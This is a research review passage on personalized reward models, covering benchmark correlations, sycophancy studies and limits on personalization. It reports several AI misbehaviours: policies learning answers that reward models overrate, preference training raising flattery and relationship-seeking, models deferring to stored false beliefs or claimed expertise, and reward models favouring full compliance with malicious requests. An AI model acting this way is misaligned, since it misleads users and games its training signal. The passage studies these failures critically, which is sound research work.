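*Personalized RewardBench* also tests whether accuracy on its pairs predicts the quality of a policy's answers. The experiments used six scalar reward models and a small policy, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. In one experiment, the policy wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. In the other, the policy trained on the reward model's scores with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and then wrote a single answer. A larger Qwen model graded the answers by the user's criteria.

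The table shows averages over the three subject areas, with each model's rank in brackets. Without selection or training, the policy's average grade was 0.136.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Grade, best of 16 | Grade, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% (1) | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% (2) | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% (3) | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
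| Skywork 3B | 66.8% (4) | 0.190 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% (5) | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% (6) | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |

Spearman's rank correlation summarizes how well two such rankings agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

For best-of-16 selection, the squared rank differences (Σd²) sum to 26, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.26. A random ordering of the six models would do at least this well about one time in three. For reinforcement learning, the sum is 22 and the correlation is 0.37, which a random ordering would match or beat about one time in four.

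One reward model accounts for much of the mismatch. InternLM2 1.8B had the lowest accuracy on the benchmark but led to the second-best answers in both tests. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. It still belongs in the analysis, but its influence shows that six models are too few to establish much about the correlation. The reported confidence intervals for each model's accuracy are narrow because there were many questions, but they don't make the correlation any more certain.

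The two rival benchmarks, which Ryan and colleagues built from Chatbot Arena and PRISM for SynthesizeMe, had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The researchers also report a larger advantage on normalized discounted cumulative gain, which gives most weight to the top of the ranking. Their benchmark scored 0.92 and 0.93, and the others scored 0.66 to 0.70. With six models, putting the best one first is enough to earn about two-thirds of the maximum score. Their benchmark did identify InternLM2 7B as the best, which is useful to a developer choosing a reward model, but this is a single success.

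In the reinforcement learning experiments, the researchers also dropped the usual requirement that the policy stay close to the original language model. Two of the six trained policies got lower grades than the untrained one, perhaps because they had learned to write answers that the reward models overrated.

More importantly, these reward models had no information about the users. The tests therefore measure whether a general reward model favors answers that meet a user's criteria, not whether a context-aware one trains a better policy. A direct test would train two policies with the same reward model, giving it the users' contexts for only one of them, and have those users compare the two policies' answers.

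### People judging answers meant for them

Two experiments come closer to that test, although neither has a separate reward model. Singh and colleagues train the policy directly on preferences. For a prompt x that includes some of the user's past choices, the reward for answer y is implicit in the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π(y | x) is the probability the trained policy gives the answer, π_ref(y | x) is its probability before training, and β sets the scale. An answer has a high reward if training made it more likely.

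The training data consisted of more than a million synthetic preferences, and the researchers found that it needed both variety and consistency. For variety, they had a language model list several viewpoints on a question and write an answer from each. For consistency, they added detail to vague personas until each one led to clear preferences. Many real people remain undecided, so this step may make the synthetic users less like real ones.

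The personalized policy beat an unpersonalized one 87% of the time in an automated evaluation with synthetic users, and 70% of the time with real people. In Bradley-Terry terms, these are score gaps of 1.9 and 0.85, so less than half of the advantage remained with real people. Some of the difference may come from replacing an automated judge with people. A 70% win rate is still substantial, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from knowing the individual and how much from learning what people generally like.

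Kirk and colleagues can separate the two because one of their four models learned from everyone's preferences together. They trained this model and a personalized model on the PRISM data, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The personalized model also learned a vector for each participant. The third model was the original Llama model, and the fourth was a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters that received a written description of the participant.

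| Model | Favorite after one answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with a vector for each user | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – | – |
| Written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The ratings run from 0 to 100, and the prices are hypothetical. Training on everyone's preferences produced about three-quarters of the gain in ratings. Adding individual vectors contributed another 1.5 points, which is small but statistically significant.

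This may be because the prompt already contains information about the user, as the researchers suggest. Someone who asks about "serial high-sensitivity troponin" probably wants a clinical answer, and a shared model can learn this without a profile. Personalization should matter more when people with different needs ask a question in the same words.

Answer length explains much of the poor result for written descriptions, so that result is weaker evidence against stated contexts than it seems. First answers averaged 262 characters with a description, 306 from the original model, and 355 from the two trained models. The odds that a participant would choose an answer rose 57% with each additional 100 characters. After the researchers adjusted for length, the descriptions no longer had a significant disadvantage in choices and rankings.

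The model's average rating also depended on what the descriptions contained. It was 52 for participants whose descriptions gave only demographic details and 59 for those whose descriptions also summarized their preferences, compared with 65 for the model with user vectors. Outdated preferences probably don't explain the shortfall, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier still reflected what they wanted.

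These Llama models were also fairly small and had no special training in using a profile, and the researchers had not optimized the prompts. The experiment therefore shows that giving such a model a profile can fail, but not what would happen if the policy had first learned to use the profile through training with a context-aware reward model.

As a side effect, the two models trained on people's choices scored 0.5 points higher than the others on a 10-point scale for sycophancy, which includes flattery and excessive agreement, and 0.6 points higher for seeking a personal relationship with the user. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after adjustment for length. Training a policy with a reward model that accurately predicts these ratings would therefore reinforce both traits.

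## When should a stated perspective not decide the judgement?

A reward model that followed every context would give high scores to false and harmful answers whenever the context called for them. Pitis and colleagues counted this as success in their tests with criteria that call for bad answers, because they wanted to know whether a model can set aside its default judgement. The same ability becomes a risk when the scores are used to train a policy. If a patient's profile includes the belief that troponin comes from the liver, a model that rewards agreement with the profile will prefer an answer that repeats the mistake.

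Nothing in the training formula stops a stated perspective from deciding a judgement it shouldn't. The Bradley-Terry loss raises the score of whichever answer won in context z, whether it won because it used plain language or because it confirmed a false belief. The RPR data don't help either, because Pitis and colleagues left out prompts with an explicitly correct answer. Their data therefore contain thousands of contexts that should decide the judgement and probably very few that a model should overrule.

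An inferred rubric can cause the same problem without any request from the user. In one rubric published by Zhang and colleagues, P-GenRM gave factuality 25 of 100 points and safety 5, because the user had never raised safety concerns. Under these weights, an answer that gets zero for safety and full marks for everything else scores 95. It beats one with full marks for safety and 90% of the other points, which scores 90.5.

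### Where the line runs

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, limits personalization according to who bears the effects. Users may decide style, tone, length, format and technical level, which mainly affect them. Accuracy, safety-critical information and the protection of third parties should stay the same for everyone. For value-laden topics, sensitive content and vulnerable users, she accepts personalization only with transparency, user control and measures against reinforcing harmful patterns.

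This principle justifies protecting third parties better than it justifies protecting accuracy, since a false belief about troponin mostly harms the patient who holds it. Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic judgements gives a stronger reason to protect accuracy. A fact about the reader can overturn the judgement that the plain answer is better, but the reader's opinion can't change which organ troponin comes from. Some facts about the reader do matter to accuracy, because a dose that is safe for an adult may be dangerous for a child. A reward model therefore has to consider the user's age, but it shouldn't treat the user's beliefs as evidence.

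A preference can also be harmless and still not apply. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, give the example of a user who likes concise writing but is working on a team report with detailed requirements. *PairPref* (2026) distinguishes applying such a preference, which makes an answer unsuitable for the task, from sycophancy, which sacrifices truth to tell users what they want to hear. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) has models decide whether to ignore a stored preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate. Ignoring it is often right, since annotators for *DRIFTLENS* (2026) judged the user's persona irrelevant to the question in 87% of cases. The exceptions mainly concerned personal experience, appearance, identity or values.

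### A beginner, a partisan and a claimed expert

Someone without medical training may want the troponin answer in one simple sentence. "Your heart muscle may be injured, so get medical help" omits most of the clinical answer but is true. "You have had a heart attack" is just as simple, but it is false for patients whose troponin rose for another reason. The request for simplicity can justify ranking the true sentence above the clinical answer, but not rewarding the false one. Omissions are harder to judge because an answer made up of true sentences can still mislead. One workable test is whether the missing fact would change what the reader does. By that test, a simple answer can omit how clinicians read a series of measurements, but not the advice to get help.

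Suppose a user supports a party that campaigns on rising crime, and asks whether crime rose in their city last year. If the records show a fall, the reward model should prefer an answer that reports the fall. The user's politics may affect how tactfully the answer corrects them and which policies it discusses. The answer may also point out that police records miss unreported crimes, as long as the party's opponents would get the same caveat. The user's perspective can count for more when the question is "What should the city do about crime?", because that question involves trade-offs between values. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each user claim in a test called SycoDrift for validity, stakes and openness, so that a grader can tell appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needs correcting.

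A claimed profession raises a different difficulty, because the reward model has no way to check it. If a lay reader falsely writes "I am the cardiologist on call" and asks what troponin means, the only cost is an answer they can't follow. The stakes are higher if they ask how much of a heart drug is lethal. Suppose a detailed answer is worth 1 point to a real clinician and does 50 points of harm when the claim is false. If 95% of such claims are true, the average value is

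0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55.

More than 98% of the claims would have to be true for the detailed answer to do more good than harm. The share of true claims would also fall over time, because people who learn that the sentence gets such answers can copy it.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) proposes a test for dangerous knowledge that doesn't depend on the user's honesty. An answer fails if someone could take the knowledge in it and use it to cause harm in a completely different setting. An explanation of troponin passes, but instructions for making a poison fail whatever reason the user gives. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has a milder rule for medical, legal and financial advice, which it accepts with a disclaimer that the advice may be unreliable and that the reader should consult a professional. The disclaimer doesn't help real cardiologists or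 stop deliberate misuse, but it protects readers who mistake general advice for a diagnosis.

### Do profiles and memories make models more sycophantic?

Researchers measure sycophancy in several ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) counts an answer as sycophantic only if it endorses a false belief signalled in the user's prompt. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines how answers change after a user objects. It calls a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one regressive sycophancy, and the opposite change progressive sycophancy. The distinction matters because a model that never changed its answer would also reject valid corrections.

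Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied how real conversations affect sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, averaging 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

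Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
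| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Knowledge of the user may not be the main cause of the increase in sycophancy. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize, which the researchers suggest may have mattered more than the information. Unrelated synthetic conversations with nothing about the students also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The GPT 5.1 result shows that the increase isn't inevitable.

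Jain and colleagues also asked the students to rate how closely political explanations matched their views, on a scale from 1 to 4. On average, the conversations made no significant difference to these ratings. But ratings were higher when a model had inferred the student's politics more accurately, by 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini per step on a five-point accuracy scale. The researchers call this perspective sycophancy, but they had asked the models for "one policy" that the government could implement on topics such as immigration. Choosing a policy the user might like is arguably a proper use of context, as long as the explanation is accurate and other options remain visible.

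Memories can distort factual answers too. Xiang and colleagues gave models objective questions along with a memory that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user's recollection from school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of these questions correctly with no memory and 56.3% to 63.4% with seven memory systems. The share of answers that matched the misleading memory rose from 18.7% to between 32.0% and 42.7%.

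Retrieving the right information doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In tasks where a memory conflicted with evidence, one system retrieved both every time, yet the smaller Qwen3-8B model was right in only 25.9% of cases.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. It tested 18 models on 200 neutral questions accompanied by a user's stored beliefs or traits. The median model failed on 97.8% of the questions, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%. These figures don't estimate how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also counted a question as failed if any of three replies was sycophantic. If each reply had an independent 70% chance of failing, about 97% of questions would fail by this rule. The benchmark is more useful for comparing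 models and remedies. One cause of failure it covers is deference to a user's claimed expertise, where the average failure rate was 92%.

Even a persona that suits the question may not help. *PersonaDual* (2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.452 on one set of objective questions without a persona, 0.426 with a matching persona and 0.345 with a mismatched one. On a second set, the matching persona lowered the score slightly more than the mismatched one did, from 0.654 to 0.615 rather than 0.624.

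*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such errors spread to learners. Small language models played students and asked larger models, playing teachers, about facts the students didn't know. The students' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the teacher had a user's history. Simulated students may believe a teacher more readily than people do, so this figure is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in human learners.

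All these experiments tested models that write answers, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. Sun and colleagues attribute an error to personalization only if a model answers correctly without the user's history and incorrectly with it. This definition would be easy to adapt to reward models. Researchers could score a true and a false answer with and without the user's belief in the context, and count how often the false answer scores higher only when the belief is included.

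### How reward models rate refusals

One study did test how reward models respond to a user's stated motive. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, wrote 45 harmless-looking requests and gave each one a benign and a malicious motive. A person asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. Five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored five kinds of reply:

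| Reply | What it does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without giving a reason |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related, safer information |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without usable details and doesn't mention a refusal |
| Full compliance | Answers the request completely |

Most of the models favored full or partial compliance when the motive was benign and direct or explained refusals when it was malicious. They were less consistent on 440 other requests that sound harmful but can be innocent in context. Two reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive. A policy's caution could therefore depend on which reward model its developers chose. A malicious user can also easily exploit the models' sensitivity to motive by claiming to be compiling a joke book.

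In an earlier part of the same study, 480 people in the United States acted out the motives and completed 3,840 evaluations of the replies. Participants preferred full compliance even when their assigned motive was malicious, so user satisfaction can't determine which requests are safe to answer. Among the four kinds of refusal, they liked partial compliance best. It lowered their positive ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did, yet the reward models often ranked it last.

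The researchers conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance. However, the partially compliant answers they used were deliberately vague and seemed complete. A patient who asked about a drug interaction could mistake such a reply for a full answer, so a low score may sometimes be deserved. Redirection makes it clearer what is being withheld, but participants liked it less. The participants were also playing a role when they rated the answers, and the researchers couldn't confirm that they stayed in character.

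### Remedies and what they cost

Developers could give fixed rules priority over the user's context. Every answer would first have to pass a safety check that doesn't receive the context, and the context-aware score would then rank only the answers that passed. In the P-GenRM example, the safe answer would win with 90.5 points because the check would have rejected the other one. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which develops a personalized reward model, suggests combining personal rewards with a shared safety model in this way as a possible direction. However, the context couldn't correct the check's mistakes, so a nurse with a good reason to ask about overdoses would get the same refusal as everyone else.

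A second score for accuracy would reveal factual errors in answers that otherwise suit the user well. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 questions, where half depend on the user's history and half have the same answer for everyone, and they score the two halves separately. Their remedy compares the model's internal state with and without the history, and uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that the history is distorting a factual answer. The strictest version removes the history's effect when this probability passes a threshold.

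Sun and colleagues report that the remedy raised the average of the two scores by more than 50%, but the remedy requires access to the model's internals, labelled examples and extra computation. A reward model could more simply score accuracy and fit separately, and count fit only when an answer reaches a minimum accuracy. Adding the accuracy and fit scores would bring back the original problem, because a close personal fit could make up for an error. None of these experiments tested such a minimum.

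Training data could also include contexts that the model should ignore. For example, a true answer could be labeled better than a false one both for a user who believes the truth and for a user who believes the falsehood. A reward model that favors the answer each user believes, scoring the true answer 3 higher in one context and 3 lower in the other, has an average loss of 1.55. One that scores the true answer 3 higher in both contexts has a loss of 0.05. These pairs train the opposite behavior from the reversal pairs, so a model would need both kinds and would have to learn which questions belong to each. *PersonaDual* applies a similar idea to a model that writes answers. Its reinforcement learning data for objective questions contain equal proportions of matching and mismatched personas, so that the model learns to use a persona only when it helps.

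Instructions and filters require fewer resources. Researchers have tested several on models with memory and found that a remedy for sycophancy can easily remove useful personalization too.

| Remedy | Effect on sycophancy or factual conflicts | Effect on useful personalization |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use memory only when appropriate (Xiang and colleagues) | Accuracy up 31.6 points with the full dialogue, 9.8 with one memory system | Accuracy down 13 to 21 points |
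| Strict filter that keeps only memories similar to the question (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Failures down from 88% to 14% | Failures up from 20% to 97% |
| Language model that selects relevant memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Almost no change in sycophancy | Failures up from 19% to 27% |

Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points in Xiang and colleagues' tests, depending on the memory system. The best compromise Pulipaka and colleagues found was a prompt with instructions to sort memories by relevance and never treat a user's opinions as facts. An algorithm had refined the prompt using earlier failures. It learned from 20 examples in each part of the benchmark, so the prompt may work less well on other kinds of question.

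Finally, users could inspect the context. Gârbacea wants people to be able to view, correct and delete what a system has inferred about them, and Jain and colleagues suggest showing which remembered details influenced each reply. Neither tested whether this reduces sycophancy. Inspection can help users catch errors in their profiles, but it does little when a profile accurately records a user's false belief. For example, the crime-conscious partisan would leave "believes that crime is rising" in place because it correctly describes their view.

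Inspection also helps protect privacy, but only partly. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions a user's past interest in facial surgery. A reward model that gives credit for mentioning the profile would encourage such disclosures. Deleting the entry may not be enough, because a system can infer health conditions or political views from seemingly innocent preferences, as Gârbacea notes. Storing less information avoids some of this risk but makes personalization less accurate.

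### Personalization within bounds, or one standard for everyone?

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) classified the benefits and risks of personalized language models and proposed to govern them through three tiers of restrictions and requirements. For the troponin question, the tiers might be a law on medical advice, a hospital's rules for its chatbot, and the patient's wish for plain language, each limited by the one above.

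Gârbacea argues for personalization because a shared standard systematically serves some people badly. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and tone gets an answer that is unsuitable in all three respects every time. She also argues that a single standard isn't neutral, because it imposes the norms of the people who supplied the training data, who are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated. However, the average benefit of individual tailoring may be small. In the PRISM-X experiment, user vectors added little beyond the gains from training on everyone's preferences. The argument from fairness is therefore stronger than the argument from average satisfaction, since a few people can gain a lot even when the average gain is small.

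Opponents reply that a shared standard makes a system accountable. If everyone gets the same treatment, an auditor who finds a bad answer has found it for all users, and people can compare what they were told. Personalization makes both harder. With 50 user profiles, 1,000 test prompts produce 50,000 answers instead of 1,000. *One Adapts to Any* also warns that a reward model trained only on one person's feedback may exaggerate that person's leanings. And people who receive different accounts of the same events have less common ground for debate.

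Gârbacea considers this a false choice, because a system can adapt its style and emphasis while keeping the same commitments to accuracy and safety. That answers the objection for the troponin question and the crime statistics. Auditors could check it by changing only the profile and confirming that the factual claims stay the same. Her argument is less convincing for the value-laden topics in her middle category, where people often disagree about the emphasis itself. Two accurate answers about immigration can leave opposite impressions if one focuses on wages and the other on refugees. Gârbacea would require personalized systems to expose users to a range of views, which limits this effect but overrides users who don't want that exposure. She suggests that transparent public deliberation should set the bounds. Until it does, the developers who write the rules and label the training data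 will decide.
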